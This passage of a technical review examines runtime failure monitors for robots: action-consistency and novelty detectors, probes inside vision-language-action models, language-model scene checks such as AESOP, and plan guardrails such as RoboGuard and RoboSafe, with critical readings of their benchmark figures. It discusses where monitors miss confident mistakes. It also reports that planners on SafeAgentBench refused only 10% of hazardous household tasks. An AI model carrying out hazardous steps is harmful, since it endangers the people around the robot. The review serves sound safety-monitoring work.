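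To provoke failures, the researchers changed the block sizes, the target positions, and the starting positions of the rope and chair. They also twisted the rope around its own axis. The twist isn't visible in the first image, but it makes the rope spring back after the robot lays it down, so a detector can notice the problem only several steps into the task.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, the highest of the methods tested, and ranged from 0.66 on block sorting to 0.96 on the chair task. On average, it caught 92% of failures and raised its alarm 30% of the way through the maximum time. It also raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

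The choice of settings makes these figures somewhat optimistic. For every method, Römer and colleagues used the window length and type of threshold that gave the best combined score for accuracy and speed across the five environments. Engineers with no failed rollouts couldn't choose settings this way, because they couldn't tell which ones caught the most failures.

Römer and colleagues also varied the rule for combining the two signals and the type of threshold, with these average results:

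| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signals | per-moment | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| both signals | conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| both signals | constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| either signal | per-moment | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| either signal | conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| either signal | constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

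The first two rows have the same balanced accuracy, 78%. Switching from the band to per-moment thresholds catches 19 percentage points more of the failures but also raises false alarms on 19 points more of the successes. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often the robot fails. For each additional failure caught, it adds four false alarms if the robot fails at 20 tables in 100, and 99 if the robot fails at 1 in 100.

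Accepting either signal with per-moment thresholds catches every failure, but it's close to useless. With 20 failures in 100 tables, it would catch about two more failures than the first row and raise 48 more false alarms. Its detection time of 0.02 means the alarm usually sounds almost as soon as the robot starts. The either-signal rule is more sensible with constant thresholds. It then catches hardly more failures than the first row, and its false-alarm rate is 57% instead of 35%, but it raises its alarms earlier.

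Römer and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the task. In surgery, an early warning may be worth many false alarms. In a warehouse, avoiding false alarms may matter more, because a misplaced parcel is seldom dangerous and a person has to check every alarm. In a care home, a robot can make minor or dangerous mistakes, such as dropping a spoon or knocking over a cup of hot tea.

When an alarm required both signals, even the band and the constant threshold exceeded their target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, probably because most test rollouts took place under changed conditions.

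### Detectors that work like a timer

STAC's running total can trigger an alarm just because a rollout has lasted a long time. Suppose successful rollouts take 40 to 60 planning steps and the total grows by about 1 per step. The threshold will then be close to 60. A robot that has failed to grasp the bowl, but keeps trying with normal movements, will pass the threshold shortly after step 60. The alarm is correct, but a simple 60-step time limit would also have caught the failure.

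Römer and colleagues found this pattern when they compared running totals with sums over a recent window. The running totals could be more accurate, but they raised alarms much later. They did best on tasks where failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones, and Römer and colleagues concluded that a running total detects failures mainly by how long the rollout lasts.

Xu and colleagues' results for STAC fit this explanation. On the ordinary nut task, a rollout took 151 time steps on average, and STAC's alarms came after 352. On the can task, the figures were 116 and 384. When the researchers replaced STAC's constant threshold with a conformal band, the alarms came earlier in all eight settings, after 119 steps on the nut task and 306 on the can task. Accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three.

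A window solves the problem only if it is shorter than the rollout. FIPER's best results used windows of 25 and 50 planning steps, but no rollout on the chair task lasted more than 22 steps, so both windows covered the whole rollout. Its per-moment thresholds reduce the effect, but once a rollout has lasted longer than most of the successes, few successes remain for comparison.

Alarms based on duration have some use, since a stalled robot needs attention. In the care home, however, they would be a nuisance, because they would also go off when a resident wants the robot to wait while she finishes her soup.

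### The same detectors in other laboratories

Both logpZO and STAC did well in their designers' own tests. Römer and colleagues later tested both against FIPER. Each cell shows the share of failures caught, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Task | FIPER | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 75% / 43% | 57% / 23% | 9% / 14% |
| Stacking blocks | 84% / 38% | 48% / 10% | 35% / 4% |
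| Pushing a T | 98% / 56% | 17% / 7% | 49% / 7% |
| Folding a pretzel | 100% / 30% | 54% / 24% | 69% / 36% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% / 7% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 25% |
| Average | 92% / 35% | 55% / 16% | 52% / 17% |

STAC's results changed most on the T-shaped block task. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* reports a balanced accuracy of over 90%, while Römer and colleagues got 71% with rollouts from the same published data. One important difference is that they added up only the last 15 steps instead of the whole rollout. If their explanation of running totals is right, some of STAC's original accuracy may have come from the length of failed rollouts.

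On block sorting, STAC detected only 9% of failures, which is lower than its false-alarm rate. The policy has several good ways to do the sorting and stacking tasks, and STAC's score jumps whenever the policy commits to one of them. Successful rollouts also contain these jumps, so they raise the threshold, and the scores of real failures stay below it.

The amount of data may partly explain logpZO's results. Xu and colleagues trained it on all the policy's training demonstrations and, in simulation, calibrated it on hundreds of successes. Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated it on 50 or 10 rollouts. But it caught every failure on the chair task with only 10, so the task matters too.

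FIPER's lead is also partly due to its thresholds. In the table, it uses per-moment thresholds, while the other two use constant ones, which are stricter. With constant thresholds, FIPER caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms on 13% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was then 73%, slightly above logpZO's 69% and STAC's 68%.

The tests were also small. Each real task had 20 test rollouts, so a single failure or false alarm can change a rate by 5 percentage points or more. In the original chair test, which had 10 successes and 10 failures, STAC caught 8 of the failures and raised one false alarm. That result is consistent with a wide range of true detection and false-alarm rates.

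### Dropped cables in a data centre

Ward and colleagues (2026) tested their world model on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician, not a learned policy, controlled the robot remotely, so the test shows whether the monitor can recognise a dropped cable, but not how it performs when a policy makes mistakes.

Ward and colleagues trained the world model on 83 normal recordings. It had about 570,000 trainable parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the competing networks, because an existing NVIDIA image encoder handled much of its image processing. They split another 14 normal recordings at random into 7 for calibration and 7 for testing, repeated this 32 times, and averaged the results. The 9 recorded failures were mostly dropped cables.

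With a target false-alarm rate of 15%, the uncertainty score caught 95.1% of failures and raised false alarms on 12.1% of normal recordings. Prediction error caught 87.5% of failures, with false alarms on 11.7% of normal recordings. Uncertainty may have done better because a single prediction can be right by luck. logpZO caught 91.3% of failures, with false alarms on 13.2% of normal recordings. The smoothness score caught 25.3% of failures, about the same as a score made of random numbers.

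The 3.8-point lead over logpZO is about a third of one failure, since each of the 9 failures counts for 11 points. The false-alarm rates are no more certain, as they varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 17 points or more because each split had only 7 normal recordings to test.

In one recording, the uncertainty score rose when the robot began three attempts to grasp a cable and gave up each time, although none of these was a failure. It rose sharply when the robot started to pull on a cable that was already plugged in, before the cable fell. The score returned to normal once the cable had dropped out of view. A monitor that displayed only the current score would have shown a normal reading at that point, so the alarm has to stay on until somebody responds. Ward and colleagues do not report detection times across the 9 failures.

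Ward and colleagues also tested the model on the simulated T-shaped block by changing its colour or reducing its friction. The uncertainty score generally rose in both cases. This is useful for friction, which a camera can't see directly, but the response to colour suggests that a patterned tablecloth might also raise the score. They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may cause false alarms.

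### Confident mistakes in familiar scenes

All of these scores would probably stay low while the care-home robot took the half-full plate. The view is familiar, and successive action chunks agree. The entropy is low because nearly all the samples lead to the same plate. A world model correctly predicts that the plate will rise with the gripper. In a graph of objects, the plate moves from the table to the gripper to the trolley, as it does in every successful rollout.

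The policy's image encoder may even have discarded any sign of whether the resident had finished. If people cleared every plate in the demonstrations used to train the policy, training did little to make the encoder preserve the difference between a full plate and an empty one. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem in their learned scores, which sometimes relied more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

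The same gap affects ordinary failures. A robot that confidently puts a bowl down in the wrong place may look normal throughout. FIPER's rule makes this harder to catch, because it raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain. A novelty detector has a better chance when the mistake produces an unusual scene, such as a bowl on the floor, but it then detects the failure only after it has happened.

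The laboratory tests probably understate the problem, because researchers usually provoke failures by changing an object's size or position, or the camera angle, and novelty detectors are designed to detect such changes.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* comes closest to measuring the gap. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Unlike STAC, the vision-language model had a written description of what the robot was supposed to do.

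## Laboratory tests of probes inside general-purpose robot models

A VLA processes the user's instruction along with the camera images, so its internal features may indicate whether the robot is on course to complete the requested task. Probes are designed to extract that information. They matter more for VLAs than for single-skill policies because the other monitors are less suited to general-purpose models.

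One VLA may clear tables, fold napkins and fetch a walking stick, and each job has its own normal behaviour. Its training data covers so many rooms, objects and robots that almost any scene loosely resembles something in it. Owners also choose such a robot partly because it can attempt new jobs, and an alarm at every new scene would defeat that purpose.

Sampling many action chunks is slow on a large model. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 21 milliseconds per step for STAC with ten sampled chunks, compared with 0.12 milliseconds for their own probe. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) took 32 samples per step and could run the sampling methods only on recordings, because they were too slow for a live robot.

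### One score for every task

Several later probes build on *SAFE*, which trains a single detector on rollouts from many tasks. Each time the VLA computes an action chunk, the detector copies h, the activations in the layer just before the model's output. A small network f turns h into a failure score, r = f(h). Training changes f but not the VLA. SAFE-MLP uses a simple network for f, while SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent one, which carries a memory of earlier steps. The alarm threshold is a conformal band.

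The engineers need to know only whether each rollout succeeded or failed, because *SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as failing. If the care-home robot carries a bowl steadily for 50 steps and then drops it, the probe is trained to treat those 50 steps as signs of failure, although almost identical steps in successful rollouts have the opposite label.

The main worry about such a probe is that it memorises how particular tasks fail. *SAFE* therefore tests its probe on tasks left out of training, as do two of the later studies.

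### Finding the moment that matters

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps the cheap labels but doesn't spread them over the whole rollout. During training, it pairs a failed rollout with a successful one and compares their highest scores. The network incurs a penalty unless the failed rollout's peak is higher by a margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − peak of failed rollout + peak of successful rollout)

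The peak can fall anywhere in the failed rollout, but the penalty shrinks fastest if the peak falls on a moment with no counterpart in the successes, such as the bowl leaving the gripper above the floor. A second penalty treats the step where the score jumps most as the probable start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. In simulation, probes trained this way had a balanced accuracy about 19 percentage points higher than probes trained with every step of a failed rollout labelled as failing.

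The tests covered three VLAs. OpenVLA and π0 ran on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. π0.5 ran on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and on two groups of tasks with a real arm. The table shows balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen ones, averaged over thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. The last column gives results for a distance method, which scores whether the features are closer to known failures or to known successes.

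| Model and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 85% / 83% | 82% / 78% | 67% / 51% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89% / 89% | 87% / 80% | 79% / 63% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 86% / 71% | 79% / 64% | 64% / 61% |
| π0.5, real cubes | 97% / 91% | 99% / 80% | 68% / 68% |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 97% / 97% | 78% / 88% | 78% / 63% |

These results are encouraging, since VLABench is the only benchmark where the new probe does much worse on unseen tasks. SAFE-LSTM scored 48% there, slightly worse than guessing. The new probe takes 1 millisecond a step, while a language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, the probe reached 84% balanced accuracy and the language model reached 71%.

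According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the alarms come close to GPT-5.2's estimate, based on the videos, of when the failure started. But balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any time, so a probe that detects a bowl on the floor scores as well as one that detects a loosening grip. A network with memory may also work partly as a timer, as STAC's running total did.

### Warnings before the mistake

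Podolinsky and colleagues used a harder test, which counts a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. Their probe, VLA-TuG, is a recurrent network that takes features from the middle of the VLA as input. These features are averaged separately over each camera's image and over the instruction.

The released data include 3,180 annotated simulated rollouts of π0.5 and of GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. Of these, 1,537 failed. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used the videos to mark the time of each failure, for about one cent per failed rollout. The failure time is when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a human operator would take over. Another 399 rollouts, 254 of them failures, came from a real arm doing eight tabletop tasks.

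In training, VLA-TuG labels every step up to the failure as failing and leaves out later steps. Podolinsky and colleagues reasoned that the later steps would teach the probe to recognise scenes that have already failed, rather than ones about to fail. Steady carrying before the failure still gets the failure label, which Hide-and-Seek is designed to avoid.

The researchers score a monitor by plotting the share of failures it catches in time against its false-alarm rate, then taking the curve's average height between false-alarm rates of 0% and 40%. A monitor that drew one random number at the start of each rollout would score about 20%, because it would catch 10% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, 30% at 30%, and so on. The table again lists seen tasks first and unseen tasks second. The first three rows are from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark from which the researchers took 218 tasks.

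| Left out of training | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Distance | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 68% / 40% | 65% / 40% | 59% / 42% | 70% / 31% | 21% / 28% |
| Combinations of familiar elements | 67% / 47% | 65% / 41% | 54% / 46% | 64% / 22% | 26% / 29% |
| A whole skill, such as stacking | 68% / 39% | 63% / 30% | 57% / 24% | 71% / 16% | 25% / 22% |
| One of eight real tasks | 48% / 26% | 45% / 25% | 40% / 20% | 43% / 20% | not tested |

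The distance method was the best of the five at catching failures on familiar skills, but it did worse than random numbers on an unseen one. VLA-TuG's performance dropped less, though its score still fell by between 30% and 42% on the simulated tasks. On unseen real tasks, it did only slightly better than chance.

Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG leads the strongest learned baseline by up to 30%. This is a relative figure from the new-skill row, where VLA-TuG scores 39% and SAFE-LSTM scores 30%. SAFE-MLP comes within one point of VLA-TuG on new combinations and beats it on new tasks. VLA-TuG also leads on the real robot, but SAFE-LSTM overtook it when the researchers moved every failure time one second later.

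The choice of labels mattered most for new skills. The same network scored 22% with *SAFE*'s labels instead of 39%. It scored about 26% when only the last 2.4 seconds before the mistake were labelled as failing, and 17% when everything after the mistake was also labelled as failing. Early steps therefore seem to contain useful warnings, perhaps because the features already reflect an awkward starting position or a misread instruction.

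However, some of those warnings may be specific to the benchmark. Both VLAs rarely failed at the ordinary LIBERO tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues added an equal number of rollouts in which something blocked part of the camera's view. A probe trained on the mixture could score well on those tasks just by recognising a blocked view.

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp, a wrong object or a lack of progress. After the researchers merged the rare kinds, its top prediction was right 20% to 26% of the time on unseen simulated tasks, compared with 14% for random guessing. The right answer was among its top three predictions 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. On unseen real tasks, its top prediction was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. These predictions are too inaccurate to be the only basis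 for choosing a fallback, but a robot could prepare for the most dangerous of the top three.

In demonstrations, the researchers paused the robot after an alarm, nudged the gripper towards the right object or place, and let the policy continue. Some of these rollouts then succeeded, but the researchers didn't measure the success rate.

### Limiting misses as well as false alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues test each candidate threshold against a limit on false alarms and a limit on misses. They use a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' *Learn then Test* (2022). For each threshold, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold broke either limit, and accepts the threshold only if that probability is very small. With 90% probability, every accepted threshold stays within both limits on new rollouts of the same kind. If no threshold passes, the engineers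 learn before deployment that the monitor can't do what they want.

With 80 successful calibration rollouts and a false-alarm limit of 15%, a threshold passes the test only if it raised alarms on at most 3 of the rollouts, or about 4%.

Podolinsky and colleagues applied the procedure to 14 runs on LIBERO-X. Their headline result is that the error bounds held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal thresholds. Several details weaken this:

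- The 86% is six runs out of seven. The procedure refused to certify the other seven.
- It refers to the false-alarm limit alone. At the 15% limit, the accompanying target for catching failures in time held in five of the seven runs.
- That target was to catch at least 15% of failures in time. Random alarms on 15% of all rollouts would satisfy both limits.
- At the same 15% limit, one of the two ordinary methods, a conformal band, held in 4 of 14 runs, or 29%.

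At a 10% limit, the new procedure certified no runs, while the ordinary methods kept to the limit in 36% and 50% of theirs.

Much of the improvement comes from more conservative thresholds. With a limit of 20%, the certified thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. Ordinary conformal thresholds set for 10% gave a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and caught 35.3%. The two sets of runs differ, but engineers could apparently get similar results on unseen tasks by halving their nominal false-alarm rate. They wouldn't get the refusal or a guarantee about misses on familiar tasks. In the seven certified runs at the 20% limit, the probe caught 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks, with false alarms on 10% of successes.

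The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The calibration sets from simulation had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures, but those from the real robot had only 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify useful limits.

### Doing without failed rollouts

VLA-FAIL needs no examples of failures, which are expensive and sometimes unsafe to collect because a real robot can break things when it fails. It combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one fires.

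One detector is a novelty detector that works on the VLA's last-layer features. It compares them with the features the model produces on its fine-tuning data, the smaller set of demonstrations that adapts a VLA to a particular job. "Unfamiliar" has a clearer meaning against this narrower set than against everything the model ever learned from. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

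Here μ is the average feature list and Σ describes how the features vary together. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where the features normally vary little. The detector calculates this distance separately for each action in the chunk and keeps the largest.

The two VLAs tested, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, produce actions by refining random noise, so their features vary even when the images don't. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by computing the features from the same noise sample every time. Fixing the noise seems to matter more than the distance formula. RND and logpZO did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the same features, but RND did much worse on π0.5 when the noise varied.

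Like STAC, the other detector checks whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap, but it uses only one sample per step. It divides the disagreement by how far the gripper moves during the overlap, so a disagreement of 1 centimetre counts five times as much during a 2-centimetre movement as during a 10-centimetre one. It then takes a running average, giving each new value a weight of 10%, so that one change of plan doesn't raise an alarm.

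Together, the detectors add 1 millisecond to π0.5's running time of 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. Preparing them takes about an hour of computing and requires the fine-tuning data, which the owner of a sealed model may not have.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per task. They used 20 successful rollouts to set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the combined rate should be at most 10%. Each cell in the table shows the share of failures caught, then the false-alarm rate. The table omits the Cups task because its published figures are identical for both models, which is probably a copying error.

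| Task | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% / 14% | 52% / 0% |
| Drawer | 69% / 33% | 96% / 7% |
| Kitchen | 89% / 12% | 100% / 14% |
| Stack T | 66% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
| Mixer | 33% / 0% | 92% / 17% |

Some of these false-alarm rates are based on very few successful rollouts. X-VLA succeeded in only about 11% of its test rollouts on Mixer and 2% on Stack T. Its 17% false-alarm rate on Mixer is therefore about one false alarm in six successes, and its 0% rate on Stack T comes from roughly one success.

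Results were steadier on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes of the LIBERO tasks to test a policy's robustness. VLA-FAIL caught 74% to 99% of failures there, and its false-alarm rates work out at 6% to 14%. The feature distance's detection rate depended heavily on the model. It caught every failure with X-VLA but only 20% to 44% with π0.5, where most detections came from the check on successive chunks.

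The feature distance usually raises its alarm earlier, since it needs no running average. Seligmann and colleagues score timing by averaging detection time over many thresholds and counting a miss as 1, so lower is better. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, VLA-FAIL scored 0.18 and STAC scored 0.31. With π0.5, the slower action-chunk entropy score from FIPER was 0.43, slightly better than VLA-FAIL's 0.47.

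None of these tests shows directly whether labelled failures are worth collecting. Seligmann and colleagues compared VLA-FAIL only with other methods that need no failures, and Podolinsky and colleagues didn't include it among their baselines. STAC, which learns from neither successful nor failed rollouts, allows an indirect comparison. It scored 22% to 29% on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, against 39% to 47% for VLA-TuG, so labelled failures did help. STAC's scores changed little between seen and unseen tasks, though, because it had learned nothing about particular tasks. The benefit of labelled failures shrinks as new tasks become less like the old ones, and little of it remained for VLA-TuG on the real robot's unseen tasks.

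### Training on altered scenes

Engineers can try to prepare a probe for changed conditions by varying familiar tasks. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions, then runs the VLA again. Relabelling the old recordings wouldn't be enough, because the robot may act differently in the altered scene. *SAFECAST* uses the new rollouts to train a *SAFE* probe, set its threshold, or both. This takes extra robot or simulator time but doesn't change the probe's design.

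They tested the result on a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, different lighting, and different starting positions. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine thresholds. A monitor that always raises an alarm gives a useful comparison:

| Model | Always alarm | *SAFE* | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
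| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Altered scenes helped in both cases, but with π0 the improved probe still did worse than a permanent alarm, which flags every rollout. A permanent alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and about 58% of these rollouts failed. It would be useless in a dining room, but a probe that worked well under these changes should still have beaten its score. With π0, using altered scenes only in training gave an F1 of 0.58, slightly better than using them in both training and calibration.

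Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that a probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts beat one trained on real rollouts. That would make failures much easier to collect, since engineers could produce them in simulation. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because nobody can be sure that the altered scenes match the ones the robot will meet. For example, engineers might think to include patterned tablecloths but not a walking frame parked against the table.

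A probe trained on labelled failures could learn to recognise mistakes that a robot makes while moving smoothly, which altered scenes and better distances can't teach it. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and actions look normal. In 37% of the failures in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, the robot made the related mistake of acting on the wrong object. To catch the half-full plate this way, the care home would need recordings in which somebody had marked which residents were still eating, and a VLA whose features differ between those residents and the ones who had finished.

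## Tests of language models that watch scenes and plans

A probe can learn to recognise a half-full plate only from labelled recordings of half-full plates. A large language model may not need such recordings, because its training text covers subjects such as meals, kitchens and road signs. Researchers have therefore used language models to judge the scene in front of a robot and to check the robot's plan before it moves.

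### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

A self-driving car's software may correctly detect switched-off traffic lights being carried by a truck ahead, but then treat them as if they controlled the traffic. A stop sign pictured on a billboard can cause the same kind of mistake. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) lists both as documented failures of self-driving systems.

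Researchers call a scene a semantic anomaly when every object in it is familiar but the combination misleads the robot. In the care home, this might be a water glass holding a resident's dentures. The glass may get a low novelty score because it looks ordinary and is in a usual place, and the robot would clear it away without any erratic motion.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues proposed a method in which a vision model describes the objects in view. A language model receives this description and some context about the robot's task, then outputs whether anything in the scene is likely to cause trouble. The method needs no recordings of past failures, but the language model takes seconds to answer and has no information about what the particular robot normally encounters.

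### A fast check and a slow one

The 2024 paper describes AESOP, a system that deals with both problems by using two language models of different sizes. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the engineers collect scenes in which the robot worked well. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, and a small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
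2. While the robot works, AESOP computes the embedding e of the current scene and compares it with every stored embedding eᵢ. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity: score = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).
3. If the score passes a threshold, a larger language model receives the description of the scene and a list of fallbacks. It outputs either "continue" or the fallback to use.
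4. Until that answer arrives, the controller makes only movements that keep the listed fallbacks reachable.

A drone that flies on at full speed while it waits for the large model's answer may no longer be able to reach its emergency landing site. AESOP's controller therefore plans several paths at once, one to the goal and one to each fallback. After an alarm, the fallback paths must all stay identical for as long as the model might take to answer, and they may separate only after that. This usually makes the drone slow down. If the model answers "continue", the drone resumes its route.

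Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time after the alarm, provided at least one fallback was reachable at the start and the large model answers within its time limit. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback the model chose. A controller that planned fallbacks but ignored the model's delay did so in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the danger appeared in 15%. The proof covers the drone's movement, so it still holds if the model chooses a bad fallback or the first check misses the anomaly.

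The large model is mainly used to dismiss harmless anomalies. For an air taxi, a nearby fighter jet is unusual and dangerous, while a plane on a known flight path may be unusual but harmless. The table shows how often several models chose a fallback in written scenarios like these. The answer times come from a separate test in which the drone's onboard computer queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a network.

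| Model | Fallback for dangerous anomalies | Fallback for harmless anomalies | Average answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), short answer | 52% | 46% | – |
| GPT-3.5, short answer | 97% | 54% | – |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, short answer | 65% | 6% | – |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, but it took 18.9 seconds to answer, and the simulated flights allowed only 1.5 seconds. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 metres a second, so it would travel 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 if it didn't slow down. On the real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was six times faster but overreacted to 28% of harmless anomalies in the written scenarios. A care-home robot could stop and wait 19 seconds for an answer, though residents might not tolerate frequent stops.

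These models are now several generations old. Newer ones are probably more accurate, but not necessarily fast enough. The language model that judged camera images in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* still took more than two seconds per answer, and the vision-language part of Sentinel was even slower.

The small model's check is much faster. Detecting the objects and computing the embedding took a total of 53 milliseconds on the drone's computer. In the demonstration, the drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the red box, the large model diverted the landing drone to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the fast check, but the large model correctly dismissed the alert and the drone landed as planned.

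### Small models that beat large ones

AESOP's fast check was also more accurate than asking a large model directly when Sinha and colleagues tested both in a driving simulator. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues had built the test scenes around failures like the truck and the billboard. The false alarm rate here is the share of normal scenes flagged, rather than the share of successful rollouts flagged.

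| Method | Anomalies caught | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on a written scene (the 2023 method) | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4 on a written scene | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V on the image, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| MPNet embedding of a written scene | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embedding of a written scene | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embedding of the image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, normal scenes from other routes | 99% | 57% |
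| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |

Mistral's lead is partly due to its input. Sinha and colleagues gave the embedding models a correct list of the objects in each scene because their object detector made mistakes on simulated images. The detector sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as an image of a stop sign, which is the distinction that matters for the billboard.

CLIP turns images directly into embeddings, so it needs no object detector. In the first CLIP test, the stored normal scenes came from the same routes as the test scenes. When Sinha and colleagues stored only scenes from other routes, CLIP flagged more than half of the normal test scenes as anomalous, because its embeddings represent what a street looks like as well as what is in it. Similarly, a monitor calibrated in one care home dining room could raise many false alarms in another.

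Text embeddings avoid this problem if the object detector works, but they still need a varied set of normal scenes. In tests on written scenarios, accuracy depended more on how many kinds of normal object the stored scenes included than on how many scenes were stored. The care home would therefore do better to record a birthday party and a visitors' day than another hundred ordinary lunches.

AESOP's threshold applies to single scenes, and its engineers set it so that about 5% of normal scenes exceed it. A robot that checks ten scenes a second would therefore flag about 1,800 of the 36,000 scenes in an uneventful hour. Many of these would be consecutive views of the same thing, but each new alarm makes the robot slow down and wait for the large model. Sinha and colleagues suggest storing the anomalies that the large model has dismissed, so that they don't trigger it again. This would save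 time, but if the large model wrongly dismissed a danger once, the fast check would stop flagging it.

### Turning a house rule into a check

Monitors can also use language models to check plans. For example, a monitor could check the planned step "carry the kettle past the resident" against a care home's rule that staff must keep hot drinks away from residents. Planners aren't reliable enough to apply such rules themselves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks, on which even the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks.

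A guardrail has to turn the house rule into something a program can test. That means settling which objects count as hot drinks, how close is too close, which actions the rule covers, and what the robot should do if a step breaks it. Engineers often write the result in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. The kettle rule could look like this:

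G ¬(carrying_kettle ∧ kettle_hot ∧ resident_within_1_m)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must never carry a hot kettle within a metre of a resident. A simple program can check the plan and reject it if all three conditions hold at any step.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model receives general safety rules and a map of the places and objects around the robot, then writes temporal-logic rules for that scene. A conventional program checks each plan against these rules. In its designers' tests, RoboGuard stopped nearly all unsafe plans and let safe ones through.

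*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that writes new checks before every step. It is meant for commands that can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene, such as turning on a microwave that may have a fork in it. A vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar cases from a memory of past risks, and writes a condition as a line of Python code. If the condition detects a danger, the guardrail blocks the step.

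*RoboSafe* also uses three kinds of rule about the order of steps. A prerequisite rule requires one action before another can happen, such as taking the fork out of the microwave. An obligation rule requires a follow-up action within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off after turning it on. An adjacency rule requires one action immediately after another. When a plan breaks one of these rules, the guardrail inserts the missing action and lets the robot return to its task.

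In tests on three simulated agents, *RoboSafe* reports 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than with leading earlier guardrails, and task performance close to that of the unguarded agents. The guardrail needs a vision-language model to process the scene before each step, which delays the step by at least the time the model takes to answer. It also saves new checks to its memory if their code runs without errors, so it can store and reuse a check that tests for the wrong thing.

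### Laboratory rules and what they leave out

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) needs no language model while the robot is moving. Yang, Ji and colleagues trained a language model to translate written laboratory rules into a fixed form with six fields: the kind of rule, the objects, the actions it covers, the condition to test, the severity and the response. One example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, covers pouring, transferring and mixing, and blocks the action if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance. The kettle rule would fit the same form, with a distance instead of the list of substances.

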